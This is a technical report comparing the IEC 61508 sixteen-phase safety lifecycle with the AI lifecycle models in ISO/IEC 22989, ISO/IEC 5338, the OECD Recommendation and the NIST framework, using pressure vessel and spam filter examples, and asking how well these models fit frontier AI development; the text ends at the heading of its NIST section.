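# AI lifecycle standards compared with the IEC 61508 safety lifecycle, and their fit to frontier models

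## What is a lifecycle model, and what is a frontier AI model?

A lifecycle model describes the stages a system passes through from first idea to retirement. Engineers use these models to plan projects, divide responsibility and decide when a system is ready for its next stage. Since 2019, standards bodies and governments have written several for artificial intelligence (AI). Safety engineers have an older one in IEC 61508, a standard for the electronic systems that shut down a chemical plant or control railway signals. Its "overall safety lifecycle" has sixteen phases, from concept to decommissioning.

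Frontier AI models do not clearly fit either tradition. A general-purpose model can perform many distinct tasks and work inside many different systems, and frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers follow a sequence of steps that grew out of research practice, and it is an open question whether any published lifecycle describes that sequence.

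### Stages and processes

The basic definitions come from *Systems and software engineering* (2023), a general standard that engineers call 15288. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) publish it jointly. It defines a lifecycle as the evolution of a system from conception through retirement, and a lifecycle model as a framework of processes and activities that a team can arrange into stages and that gives everyone involved a common reference.

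A lifecycle model is useful mainly as a common reference, so that a buyer and a supplier mean the same thing when they say "development is finished". Project teams also design lifecycle models to help manage a project's progress, according to the final draft of a companion guide, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-1 (2023), which shares the main title *Systems and software engineering*. The guide covers six generic stages: concept, development, production, utilization, support and retirement.

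The main process standard for AI is ISO/IEC 5338, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology* (2024). Under it, a team can set entry and exit criteria for each stage, such as requiring a model to pass certain tests before it leaves development. Different organisations can also own different stages, as is common in AI, where one company may supply the data, a second train the model and a third run the product.

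A stage is a period with a place in an order, though 15288 notes that stages often overlap. A process is a set of activities with a purpose and outcomes, and it may run in several stages. For example, while designing a spam filter, a team might check the written requirements for contradictions. After training the filter, they test it on mail that wasn't used to train it. A year later, after spammers have changed their wording and the team has retrained the filter, they repeat the test. These checks fall in different stages, but they all belong to one process, verification.

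A document can therefore list processes in great detail and leave their order almost entirely open. Engineers call such a list a process reference model. Both 15288 and ISO/IEC 5338 let the user choose the lifecycle, so two companies could carry out every process in the same standard and still arrange their work quite differently. Dependencies between processes impose some order, since a team has to implement a function before it can verify it, and should verify it before deploying it. But distinct stages can run at the same time, as development and operation do in ISO/IEC 5338's example of agile software development.

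### The five documents

This report compares the IEC 61508 safety lifecycle with four AI documents. ISO/IEC 22989 defines concepts and terms and includes an example lifecycle, and ISO/IEC 5338 builds on it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI system lifecycle in its *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The fourth document is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

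| Document | Issuer | Date | Kind of document | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | ISO and IEC | 2022 | International standard: concepts and terms | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | ISO and IEC | 2023 | International standard: lifecycle processes | Voluntary |
| Recommendation on AI | OECD | 2019, revised May 2024 | Intergovernmental recommendation | Not legally binding |
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | NIST | January 2023 | Guidance on managing risk | Voluntary |
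| IEC 61508 | IEC | 1998, second edition 2010 | Basic safety standard in seven parts | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |

IEC 61508 is voluntary, but a buyer can write it into a contract, which obliges the supplier to meet it. Part 4 of the standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), carries the usual notice that IEC publications are recommendations for international use. Independent bodies, not IEC, issue certificates of conformity. IEC 61508 is also a "basic safety publication", meaning that committees writing standards for particular industries should build on it where they can. It therefore also affects companies that follow those industry standards but have never read IEC 61508 itself.

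The OECD text has 47 adherents, and according to the OECD, the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use its definitions of an AI system and its lifecycle in their rules and guidance.

The second edition of IEC 61508 is currently in force. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists the third edition for early 2027, and Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3* gives 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on Part 1.

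IEC and the OECD write "phase" where ISO/IEC 22989 and 5338 have "stage". The two words mean the same thing.

### Hazard, risk and functional safety

An example from IEC's introductory guide to the standard, IEC (2004), helps explain the safety terms. A machine has a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51 and written for people who draft standards, sets the general vocabulary. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the spinning blade. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Both vary a good deal even for this one machine, because the injury could be a bruise or the loss of a hand, and the operator may lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month.

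Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A safe machine therefore still carries some risk, and how much is acceptable depends partly on social judgement.

These definitions are narrower than the ones AI policy uses. The OECD list of AI risks includes harmful bias and threats to privacy, labour rights and intellectual property, most of which would not count as harm under Guide 51. Systems engineers use "risk" in a third sense, defined in ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be positive or negative. A company's risk management process can therefore be thorough but deal mainly with problems such as late delivery.

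Guide 51 ranks the ways of reducing risk: first inherently safe design, such as a blade that nobody needs to reach, then guards and protective devices, and then information for users. Design comes first because its properties tend to stay effective, whereas guards can fail or people can defeat them, and users may ignore instructions.

The IEC defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. One example is a sensor in an electric motor that cuts the power before the motor overheats. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't respond to an input.

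The blade machine's protection is an interlock, a switch that cuts the motor and applies a brake when the cover rises. A hazard analysis determines what this safety function must do, which is to stop the blade within one second when the cover rises by 5 mm or more. A risk assessment determines how reliably it must do so. IEC 61508 grades this reliability in four safety integrity levels (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. In IEC's example, the interlock is assigned SIL 2.

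The grades correspond to target failure rates. For a single protection system that acts only occasionally, the most demanding target IEC 61508 allows is an average 1 in 100,000 chance of dangerous failure each time it has to act. For one that works continuously, the limit is one dangerous failure per billion hours, or roughly 114,000 years. According to IEC, these limits reflect what relatively complex systems could achieve at the time of writing.

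In *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*, Johnson calls the machine itself the "equipment under control", which means the machinery, apparatus or plant whose risks the safety functions are meant to reduce. Johnson adds that engineers should assess the equipment's risk independently of the measures meant to reduce it, because otherwise they cannot tell how much reduction they need.

### Verification and validation

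Verification means checking whether an output meets its requirements. Validation means checking whether the finished system does what its intended use demands, in the place where people will use it. To verify the interlock, an engineer lifts the cover 5 mm and times how long the blade takes to stop. Suppose it stops in 0.9 seconds, but cleaners on the factory floor can get a hand inside in half a second. The interlock passes verification, but validation should reveal that the requirement was wrong. Validation has a narrower meaning in IEC 61508. Engineers check the finished safety system against its safety requirements, so they have to find any mistake in those requirements earlier, in the hazard analysis.

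Programmers write a traditional program to behave exactly as defined, while a trained model only comes as close as possible to the desired behaviour. Under ISO/IEC 5338, developers therefore verify a model statistically, by running it on a dataset of inputs with known desired outputs and measuring how often it is wrong and how large its errors are. It is very difficult to judge from a model's parameters whether the model is correct.

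The term "validation" is easy to misread. Machine-learning engineers call the data they use to choose between candidate models "validation data", but ISO/IEC 5338 makes this choice part of the verification process. The standard also has a process called continuous validation, which means repeatedly testing a deployed model for drift and loss of performance. So when an AI developer reports having "validated" a model, the word could refer to any of three activities, and a safety engineer would probably assume a fourth.

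### How a frontier model is made

Developers first collect and filter data, including text, computer code and images, much of it from the public web. They then pretrain the model, which is the first and usually largest training run. A training program adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numerical parameters, until the model predicts its data well, typically by predicting the next fragment of text. The run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Nobody specifies each task the model should learn. Skills such as translation or programming emerge from prediction on a broad body of data, and the developer tests the model to find out which skills it has and how strong they are. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring method rewards the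 better attempts. After post-training, the model can follow instructions, refuse certain requests and work through long tasks with software tools.

Developers test intermediate versions of the model as well as the final one for useful skills, for dangerous capabilities such as help with cyberattacks, and for unwanted behaviour. They then embed the model in a system, meaning the software that runs it, the tools it can use, and the safeguards around it, such as monitoring, limits on access, and classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. The company's staff often use a new model before anyone outside can. Developers can release the model in an app, let other companies' software connect to it, or offer the weights for download. Customers may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on narrower data. Developers go on to produce further versions, often from the same pretrained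 model, so one version may be in wide use while its successor is still in training.

### A known machine and an unknown use

The maker of the blade machine knows what the machine is for, who will clean it and what can go wrong, and the safety method relies on that knowledge. According to IEC's guide, engineers must fully determine the functional safety requirements before they design the safety-related system. The risk procedure in ISO/IEC Guide 51 starts earlier, with identifying the likely users. The second step is to identify the intended use and assess the reasonably foreseeable misuse, and hazards are considered after that.

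A frontier developer about to start pretraining can answer those first two questions only in very broad terms. The users could be almost anyone, and the use could be anything people do with language or code. Some hazards depend on skills that the model does not yet have and that the developer may not have predicted. The broad range of uses also makes validation difficult, because validation checks a system against its intended use.

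The contrast is less sharp than it first looks. When a supplier gives no information about use, Guide 51 relies on "generally understood patterns of usage", and a company building its fifth chatbot model knows a lot about how people use chatbots. Suppliers can also apply IEC 61508 to sensors and other components meant for every industry, without knowing which plant will install them. Untestable complexity is not new either, since IEC's guide acknowledged in 2004 that electronic safety systems are usually too complex for anyone to test all their possible behaviour.

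Still, a sensor maker knows what the sensor measures before building it. A frontier developer learns much of what a model can do only after training it, and other companies then use it in ways the developer never considered. IEC's guide also includes the principle that nobody can determine safety without considering the whole system and the environment it interacts with. A general-purpose model has thousands of such systems and environments, most of which do not exist when pretraining begins. The problem for any lifecycle is when a developer should do the hazard analysis that IEC 61508 puts near the start.

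## What does IEC 61508 require, phase by phase?

Hazard analysis is the third of the sixteen phases in IEC 61508, and the design of an electronic safety system starts only in the tenth. In between, engineers turn what they know about the hazards into requirements and plans. Each phase has its own clause in Part 1 of the standard. To claim conformity, a company must show that it has satisfied all the relevant requirements and so met the objectives of each clause. The records of each completed phase must contain enough information for people to carry out the later phases.

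Stewart, writing for the safety consultancy exida, calls the sixteen steps "nominal" and says a company can use any safety lifecycle. It would still have to meet the same objectives, so it can rename or regroup phases more easily than it can skip one. The IEC allows exemptions from some requirements for simple systems with a dependable field record, if the company justifies them.

SP Technical Research Institute of Sweden's poster of the 2010 edition, *Functional Safety*, shows the phases in the order below. Here, "electronic" covers electrical, electronic and programmable electronic systems, which IEC abbreviates as "E/E/PE".

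| Phase | Main input | Main output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Concept | What people know about the plant | Description of the equipment, its controls and its surroundings |
| 2. Overall scope definition | That description | Limits of the hazard analysis |
| 3. Hazard and risk analysis | Description and limits | Hazardous events, their causes and their risks |
| 4. Overall safety requirements | Results of the hazard analysis | Safety functions, and how much each must reduce the risk |
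| 5. Overall safety requirements allocation | Overall safety requirements | A decision on what will carry out each function |
| 6. Operation and maintenance planning | Requirements and allocation | Plan for phase 14 |
| 7. Safety validation planning | Requirements and allocation | Plan for phase 13 |
| 8. Installation and commissioning planning | Requirements and allocation | Plan for phase 12 |
| 9. Electronic system safety requirements specification | Functions allocated to electronic systems | Detailed specification |
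| 10. Realisation of electronic systems | Detailed specification | Finished electronic systems |
| 11. Other risk reduction measures | Functions allocated to other measures | Finished valves, walls and so on |
| 12. Installation and commissioning | Finished systems, plan from phase 8 | Systems in place and ready for use |
| 13. Safety validation | Installed systems, overall requirements, plan from phase 7 | Evidence that the systems meet the requirements |
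| 14. Operation, maintenance and repair | Validated systems, plan from phase 6 | Continued protection, records of tests and failures |
| 15. Modification and retrofit | Request for a change | Approved change, return to an earlier phase |
| 16. Decommissioning or disposal | Decision to retire the equipment | Equipment safely out of service |

After phase 5, the diagram splits into three branches: planning (phases 6 to 8), electronic systems (phases 9 and 10) and other measures (phase 11). The branches meet again at installation.

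### From concept to allocation

For example, a company might heat a liquid in a closed steel vessel. A controller switches an electric heater on and off to hold the temperature steady, which normally keeps the pressure at about 6 bar, or six times atmospheric pressure. The manufacturer rated the vessel for 10 bar. If the heater stays on too long, the pressure keeps rising, and the vessel can burst and kill people nearby.

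In the concept phase, engineers collect the facts about the equipment under control (EUC) and its surroundings that the later phases depend on. They first have to decide what the EUC is, which isn't always obvious. *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) explains the early phases with the example of pedestrians crossing a busy road. Fowler treats the flow of traffic as the EUC because it endangers the pedestrians.

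The vessel is an easier case. The equipment is the vessel with its heater and pipes. The temperature controller is the "EUC control system", the system that makes the equipment run as the operator wants. The engineers also record who works nearby, which laws apply to pressure vessels and how the company maintains its vessels.

Scope definition sets the limits of the hazard analysis. According to USPAS's *Controlling Risks* (2012), a set of course slides from the US Particle Accelerator School, this means deciding which equipment, outside events and types of accident trigger to include. For the vessel, the company might include a blocked outlet and a fire in the next building, but leave out burns from hot pipes because another assessment covers them. Electric shock from the safety electronics is also excluded, because IEC 61508 doesn't cover hazards created by the safety equipment itself.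 Fowler points out that, according to the standard, engineers may have to go back and forth several times between the scope and the hazard analysis, so these limits can change.

The hazard and risk analysis has three steps. Engineers first identify the hazards and hazardous events in every mode of operation, including faults, foreseeable misuse and rare situations such as restarting after cleaning. Since the second edition in 2010, they have also had to consider malicious and unauthorised acts.

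Next, they work out what could cause each event. The vessel might burst because the temperature sensor sticks at a low reading and the controller keeps heating. An operator might close the outlet valve and forget to switch the heater off, or an intruder might change the temperature setting over the network. Finally, the engineers estimate the risk of each event, or at least its consequences.

Throughout the analysis, the engineers assume there is no protection in place. Fowler finds that people in parts of the transport sector misunderstand this point. They concentrate on how reliably the protection works and pay too little attention to how much it could reduce the risk. For example, a relief valve, which lets steam out when the pressure gets too high, might open every time and still be too small to release steam as fast as the heater makes it. Fowler therefore argues that engineers should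 first work out how much a safety function would reduce the risk if it never failed, and only then how often it may fail.

In phase 4, the engineers write an overall safety function for each hazardous event. For the vessel this could be "keep the pressure below 10 bar". The wording deliberately names no technology. Fowler's equivalent for the road is to keep pedestrians and moving traffic apart in time or space, which allows a crossing with lights, a footbridge or an underpass. If the company wrote "install a pressure switch" at this point, it could miss better solutions, such as a heater too weak to raise the pressure to 10 bar.

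The requirements also state how much each function must reduce the risk, or how rarely the hazardous event may happen. The standard limits how far a company can lower its risk estimate by claiming that its ordinary controller rarely fails. If the company claims fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), the controller itself counts as a safety system and has to meet IEC 61508.

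Allocation means deciding what will carry out each function. The company chooses two protections for the vessel. A pressure sensor connected to a small safety computer will cut off the heater at 8 bar, and a relief valve will open at 9 bar. Only the electronic protection gets a SIL, which strictly belongs to the safety function, not to the sensor or the computer. An operator who watches a gauge and presses a stop button could also be part of a safety system, although the standard doesn't cover the human side of design in detail.

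*Understanding Safety Life Cycles*, an article on the trade site Automation.com, assigns these first five phases to the plant's owner, probably working with expert consultants, and the next eight to the owner and contractors together. This makes sense for the vessel because the owner knows what it is for and who works near it.

Fowler finds most of the standard's key principles in the early phases and considers realisation and operation less specific to it. That seems fair for installation and maintenance, which any careful manufacturer would do in roughly the same way. But realisation is more specific to the standard than Fowler suggests, since two full parts of the standard deal only with it.

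### Planning and building

The three planning phases come before the design and prepare for later phases in reverse order, starting with operation, then validation, then installation. In phase 6, the company decides how often technicians will test the heater cut-off and what operators must do while it is out of service for repair.

The validation plan in phase 7 describes how to show that the cut-off works and what counts as a pass. To avoid overheating a full vessel, the plan might have a technician apply pressure to the sensor alone with a hand pump. In phase 8, the company plans who will fit each part, in what order, and how to decide that the equipment is ready to run.

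Planning this early is useful because the plans affect the design. To test the sensor alone, the technician needs somewhere to connect the hand pump, and adding that connection costs much less while the vessel is still a drawing than after it is built.

Phase 9 produces a detailed specification for the electronic system. The overall requirement was only to keep the pressure below 10 bar. The specification requires the system to cut the heater's power within five seconds of the pressure reaching 8 bar and keep it off until a person resets it. The system must also cut the power if the sensor's signal disappears.

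In phase 10, realisation, engineers design and build that system. This phase contains two smaller lifecycles that run in parallel, one for the electronic system and its hardware (Part 2 of the standard) and one for the software (Part 3). *Understanding the IEC 61508 Lifecycle* (2026), by the testing and certification company Intertek, says the overall safety requirements specification keeps them closely linked. Each smaller lifecycle has its own requirements, validation plan, design work, integration, operating procedures and validation, so it repeats much of the overall lifecycle.

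For the vessel, the hardware engineers choose the sensor, the computer and the switch that cuts the power. Programmers write the code that compares the pressure reading with 8 bar. The two lifecycles meet when the team loads the code onto the computer and tests them together. A fault may show up only then, for example if the sensor sends its reading in a unit the programmers didn't expect.

The standard regulates this work closely because nobody can estimate the probability of every kind of failure. Switches wear out, and engineers can estimate from experience how often a given type fails. But a programming mistake is in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. Engineers call such failures systematic, and IEC accepts that in general nobody can put a probability on them.

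IEC 61508 instead sets requirements, based on industrial experience and judgement, for avoiding and controlling the underlying faults. A company that meets all the requirements may claim that its safety function achieves the target failure rate. The claim therefore depends on how the engineers worked as well as on how the finished system behaved in tests.

This is more a convention than a measurement, and its validity depends on the experience behind it. Industry has decades of experience with pressure sensors and control software but only a few years with large trained models, so a developer who followed an equally strict procedure for such a model would have much weaker grounds for claiming a particular failure rate.

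Phase 11 covers everything else that reduces the risk. For the vessel, this is mainly the relief valve. The International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, in its account of an early draft of the standard, gives relief valves as an example of mechanical risk reduction. A strong wall between the vessel and the offices would also belong here. IEC 61508 leaves the design of these measures to other standards and to the company. Fowler notes that specifying them is outside the standard's scope, and IEC's tables on the required independence of safety assessors cover every phase except this one.

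### From installation to disposal

In phase 12, fitters install both protections and commission them, which includes connecting the power and calibrating the sensor. They work from the plan made in phase 8, and they record what they installed and any faults they found. For example, they might find that someone has left a small valve closed between the vessel and the sensor, so the sensor would read zero whatever the vessel's pressure.

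Validation then checks the installed protections against the overall requirements from phase 4. A technician pumps the sensor up to 8 bar, and the heater switches off in three seconds, which satisfies the detailed specification from phase 9. But the heating element stays hot for several minutes, and the engineers calculate that the pressure in a full vessel would keep rising past 9 bar. The relief valve would then have to limit the pressure, and the engineers need to check whether they allocated that function to it in phase 5. They could miss this problem if they tested the electronic system only against its own specification.

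The USPAS slides also list validation questions about people and paperwork, so a heater cut-off that works perfectly is not enough to pass on their list. The questions cover whether maintenance procedures exist and have been verified, whether the company has a procedure for managing changes, and whether the operators are qualified and trained.

Operation, maintenance and repair usually last longer than all the earlier phases together. The company follows its plan from phase 6, tests the cut-off every six months, repairs what fails and keeps records. It should also record how often the cut-off has to act. Suppose the company assumed in its hazard analysis that the cut-off would have to act once in ten years, but it acts five times in the first year. Even if it worked each time, the analysis was wrong and the vessel is more dangerous than the company thought.

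A discovery like that can lead to modification, phase 15, as can a new business plan, such as using the vessel for a liquid that gives off heat as it reacts. Before anyone makes the change, engineers examine what it would affect and return to the appropriate earlier phase. With the new liquid, cutting off the heater no longer stops the pressure from rising, so they have to go back to the hazard analysis.

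Decommissioning has its own phase because the equipment can still hurt people while workers take it apart. Automation World's *Safety*, which seems to describe the related standard for the process industry, lists keeping the required safety functions working during decommissioning as one aim. The company therefore keeps the cut-off and the relief valve in service until workers have emptied the vessel and disconnected the heater. It also checks whether any other equipment relies on the same safety computer. In the 1998 definition that USPAS quotes, the safety lifecycle ends only when none of the safety systems is still available for use.

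### Work that runs through every phase

Four activities have no phase number because they apply throughout: management of functional safety, documentation, verification and functional safety assessment.

Management means deciding who is responsible for each phase and making sure they are competent. For the vessel, one important decision is who may allow a restart after the cut-off has acted. If nobody is assigned that decision, the night-shift operator will probably make it.

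IEC 61508 requires documentation to be accurate, easy for its users to understand and searchable, with version numbers so that people can find the latest revision. It doesn't have to be on paper. Years after installation, a technician might find that the heater cuts off at 8.5 bar instead of 8. Good records would show whether someone approved the change or whether the sensor has drifted.

Every phase includes verification, whereas overall validation is a phase of its own. After allocation, for example, someone checks that each safety function from phase 4 has at least one protection to carry it out. After phase 9, someone checks that the specification for the heater cut-off agrees with the allocation. These checks let the team find a mistake before later work depends on it.

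A functional safety assessment is broader. SP Technical Research Institute of Sweden's poster defines it as an evidence-based investigation to judge the functional safety that the protections achieve. Part 1 sets minimum levels of independence for the assessor, who may have to come from another department or organisation. The company's own engineers can verify that they followed the specification, but after two years of work on a vessel, they are poorly placed to judge whether it is safe enough.

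### How the 1998 edition numbered the phases

Both editions of IEC 61508 have sixteen phases, but phases 9 to 11 differ. Specifying the electronic system was part of realisation in the first edition and is a separate phase in the second. The second edition also has one phase for other kinds of protection, where the first had two.

| Phase | 1998 edition | 2010 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Realisation of electronic systems | Safety requirements specification for electronic systems |
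| 10 | Realisation of safety systems using other technology | Realisation of electronic systems |
| 11 | Realisation of external risk reduction facilities | Other risk reduction measures |

Under the 1998 edition, the vessel's relief valve would fall in phase 10, as a safety system using other technology, and the wall in phase 11, as an external facility. In 2010 IEC combined the two categories, so both now belong to phase 11. The new phase 9 makes the detailed specification a separate output, which someone can verify before the design begins.

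Readers need to know which edition a text follows, since "phase 10" could mean either the relief valve or the heater cut-off. Some texts also kept the old terms after the new edition came out. The USPAS slides from 2012 refer to "external risk reduction facilities", and the Swedish poster combines the 2010 diagram with definitions in the 1998 wording.

### Where the third edition stands

IEC circulated a draft of the new Part 1 for voting from 14 February to 9 May 2025. The draft keeps the same sixteen phases in the same order, so a comparison with the 2010 lifecycle should remain valid after the new edition appears. It adds a clause on functional safety audits. It also sets minimum levels of independence for verification, validation and audit, whereas the tables in the 2010 edition of Part 1 set them only for assessment.

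The final drafts have since reached the approval stage. IEC registered the final text of Part 2 for approval on 29 May 2026, according to the catalogue of Albania's standards body. Voting on the new Part 2 (IEC, 2026) and the new Part 7 closes on 13 November 2026, the same date as for Part 1, according to their catalogue entries.

The timetable has already slipped a little, since one catalogue had listed 7 September 2026 as Part 1's publication date. The 61508 Association's forecast of early 2027 is still plausible if the votes succeed, but it may be old, because the association's undated page also describes the draft for voting as due in early 2026, a year after the draft of Part 1 went out.

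Most of the changes listed in the catalogues do not change the lifecycle's structure. IEC mentions more detailed competence requirements and a clarification about artificial intelligence in the scope. The new Part 3, IEC (2026), adds requirements for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that the software still does what it did before. For the vessel, a programmer who corrects how the computer displays the pressure would have to show that the computer still cuts off the heater at 8 bar.

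## What stages do the AI lifecycle models contain?

All four AI documents divide the lifecycle less finely than IEC 61508, and the longest list has eight stages. The OECD published the first list in 2019. NIST adapted its lifecycle from OECD work, ISO/IEC 22989 has an annex that maps its stages to the OECD's, and ISO/IEC 5338 uses the stages from ISO/IEC 22989. The four lists agree on most points, but this is weak evidence that the stages are right, because the later lists were not developed independently.

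### The OECD's phases

The OECD's 2019 Recommendation divides the AI lifecycle into four phases. The first, "design, data and models", covers planning, data collection and model building, in whatever order suits the project. The other three are verification and validation, deployment, and operation and monitoring. CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the same four phases in the text that the OECD adopted on 8 November 2023. That update changed the definition of an AI system but not the lifecycle.

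The first phase might take a few weeks for a spam filter, but for a frontier model it would include data collection, pretraining and post-training, which is almost everything the developer does before the final tests. Grouping all of that into a single phase gives the developer little help in deciding when to stop and check something.

On 3 May 2024 the OECD replaced the four phases with seven:

1. Plan and design
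2. Collect and process data
3. Build models, adapt existing models to specific tasks, or both
4. Test, evaluate, verify and validate
5. Make available for use, or deploy
6. Operate and monitor
7. Retire or decommission

Most of the increase comes from splitting the old first phase into three. The more interesting changes are adaptation and retirement.

The OECD's 2019 wording mentioned only "model building". A company that wanted a spam filter then would probably have trained one itself. By 2024 it could fine-tune an existing general-purpose model on a few thousand of its own messages. The new wording covers this, but it puts building and adapting a model in the same phase. A frontier developer who pretrains a model and a customer who fine-tunes it a year later are both in phase 3, working on versions of the same weights. The OECD does not say whether these are part of one lifecycle or two.

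Retirement is now a phase, whereas previously it was only a decision that could be made during operation. Elsewhere in the Recommendation, the OECD asks for ways to decommission a system safely if it risks causing undue harm. However, the revision kept the old sentence that places the decision to retire a system in the operating phase. No phase clearly covers a developer's decision to shelve a trained model because it is too dangerous to release. But the OECD says that a lifecycle "typically" involves phases that "include" these seven, so the developer can add one.

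A smaller change adds "make available for use" alongside "deploy" in phase 5. This suits a developer who publishes a model's weights for download and never runs the model for anyone.

The OECD's definition is three sentences long and doesn't describe the work in any phase. The OECD says the phases often repeat and need not run in sequence. It also asks for risk management in every phase rather than giving it a phase of its own. The definition works well as shared vocabulary for governments, but engineers couldn't use it to plan a project.

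### The eight stages of ISO/IEC 22989

ISO/IEC 22989 has eight stages: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement.

For example, a company that wants a spam filter could begin with inception, when it works out what it needs and whether it should train a model, since a list of blocked senders might be enough. In design and development, it collects messages and trains the filter. It then tests the filter, installs it on the mail servers and monitors how many good messages end up in the junk folder. If too many do, the company re-evaluates the filter. At retirement, it switches the filter off for good.

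The OECD's list includes neither re-evaluation nor continuous validation. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text of ISO/IEC 5338, development and deployment can repeat several times during re-evaluation to fix bugs and update the system, so one stage can contain others. This is realistic, because most software spends its working life in this loop, but it makes a system's current stage harder to identify than a pressure vessel's.

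ISO/IEC 22989 applies the continuous validation stage to systems that use continuous learning, which it defines as incremental training while the system is in operation. Suppose the spam filter adjusts itself each time a user moves a message to the junk folder. The filter that runs on Friday then differs from the one the company tested on Monday, so somebody has to keep testing it. A filter whose parameters stay fixed after release doesn't have this problem, and the 22989 lifecycle has no continuous validation stage for it.

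Most frontier models are like the fixed filter, because developers normally freeze a version's weights when they release it and train the next version separately. On a strict reading, a chatbot with millions of users therefore needs only the ordinary operation and monitoring stage. This seems wrong for a product whose users keep finding new uses for it. ISO/IEC 5338 later dropped the condition.

The standard is also dated. It came out in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT. Its annex on the OECD lifecycle dates from when that lifecycle had four phases, so it can't be used to map the standard to the later seven. ISO lists two amendments in development. The distributor iTeh Standards lists a 2025 draft amendment on generative AI, whose description mentions uses such as chatbots and code generation.

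Other standards keep reusing the stages in ISO/IEC 22989. In *A Review of AI Life Cycle-related Standards*, Cepeda-Zapata, Loughran and colleagues looked for standards that could help companies put AI into medical devices. They searched the UK's AI Standards Hub database in November 2024 and March 2025 and found 33 standards written specifically for AI. The other standards they collected referred to ISO/IEC 22989 more than to any other document. A newer technical specification on verifying and validating AI systems, TS 42119-3, also relies on the 22989 stages (ISO, 2025). ISO is also preparing a method for grading how well an organisation carries out its AI processes, which uses the stages from 22989 and the processes from 5338. A change to the eight stages would therefore affect several other documents.

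### The 33 processes of ISO/IEC 5338

The first edition of 5338, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), came out in December 2023. Its catalogue has 33 processes, in four groups:

- **Agreement** (2): acquisition and supply, or buying and selling.
- **Organisational project-enabling** (6): what a company provides for all its projects, such as infrastructure, staff and quality management.
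- **Technical management** (8): running a project, including planning, decisions, risk management and keeping track of versions.
- **Technical** (17): the engineering itself, from analysing the business problem to disposing of the system.

Thirty of these come from the general standards for systems and software, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 and 12207. The three new ones are knowledge acquisition, AI data engineering and continuous validation, all in the technical group.

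Each of the 33 processes is labelled generic, modified or AI-specific. Generic processes, such as infrastructure management and system architecture definition, are identical to those in the older standards. AI-specific processes have no direct basis in those standards, and only the three new processes have this label. Most processes are labelled modified, meaning they fall between these two categories.

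A modified process in ISO/IEC 5338 keeps its original purpose. In most cases it also keeps the original outcomes, activities and tasks, and the standard only adds points to consider. Under acquisition, for example, a company should consider that it may be buying data as well as products, and that it is very difficult to define an acceptable dataset in a contract. Other points are that managers can't judge a project's progress by counting lines of code, and that teams should record their experiments so that nobody repeats them. In portfolio management, where a company chooses which projects to fund, it should allow for training that may take a long time.

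The standard adds a little more to configuration management, the process of controlling versions. It introduces an activity for automatically returning to an earlier model when a new one performs badly. It also includes a warning that a version number no longer guarantees how a system will behave, because two installed copies of the same version may behave differently.

The 5338 standard evidently treats AI development as ordinary systems engineering with some extra hazards. Its introduction recommends extending traditional processes as the efficient approach, partly because most AI systems also contain ordinary code and databases. This approach clearly suits the spam filter, but it less obviously suits a frontier developer, which mainly runs large experiments with partly unpredictable results. The standard partly allows for this unpredictability by recommending flexible plans for creating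 models and describing requirements that a team refines after seeing prototypes.

### How the processes fit the stages

Figure 3 of ISO/IEC 5338 lays the technical processes over the stages from 22989. The arrows between stages show the usual direction, but a team can go against them, for example by returning to design after a failed test. The accompanying text links the main steps in making a machine learning model to processes:

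| Step | Process |
|---|---|
| Set requirements for the model | System requirements definition |
| Acquire and update data | AI data engineering |
| Prepare data | AI data engineering |
| Train, retrain and tune the model | Implementation, maintenance |
| Test the model before deployment | Verification |
| Deploy the model | Transition |
| Test the model after deployment | Continuous validation |

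A frontier developer would find pretraining, post-training and every later fine-tuning run on the fourth line.

These steps omit the ordinary validation process. The full catalogue lists it after transition, the process of moving a system to the place where people will use it. IEC 61508 has the same order, with installation in phase 12 and validation in phase 13. In 22989, however, the "verification and validation" stage comes before deployment. The two are compatible because the catalogue's order doesn't dictate the order of the work. But a team that follows only the stages could finish all its validation in the laboratory and never check the system where people use it.

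ISO/IEC 5338 also extends continuous validation to systems that do not keep learning, citing technical malfunctions and two kinds of drift. In data drift, the inputs change, as when spammers start sending pictures instead of text. In concept drift, the right answer changes, as when employees begin to want newsletters that they used to report as spam. Both kinds of drift can happen to a model with fixed weights, so this version suits a frontier model much better.

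ISO/IEC 5338 separately lists steps for heuristic models, which people write as explicit rules instead of training on data. That list ends with deployment and includes no later test. This is a gap in the extension, because a hand-written spam filter would go out of date just as quickly as a trained one.

Cepeda-Zapata and colleagues gave each standard they collected a score out of five, based on how fully it describes AI development and how easily its terms fit the software standard for medical devices. ISO/IEC 5338 received 4 points, ISO/IEC 22989 received 3.5 and NIST's framework received 2. The scores depend partly on the medical purpose, but the ranking is fair even if judged only on detail, although NIST's framework had a different aim.

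### NIST's lifecycle and its four functions

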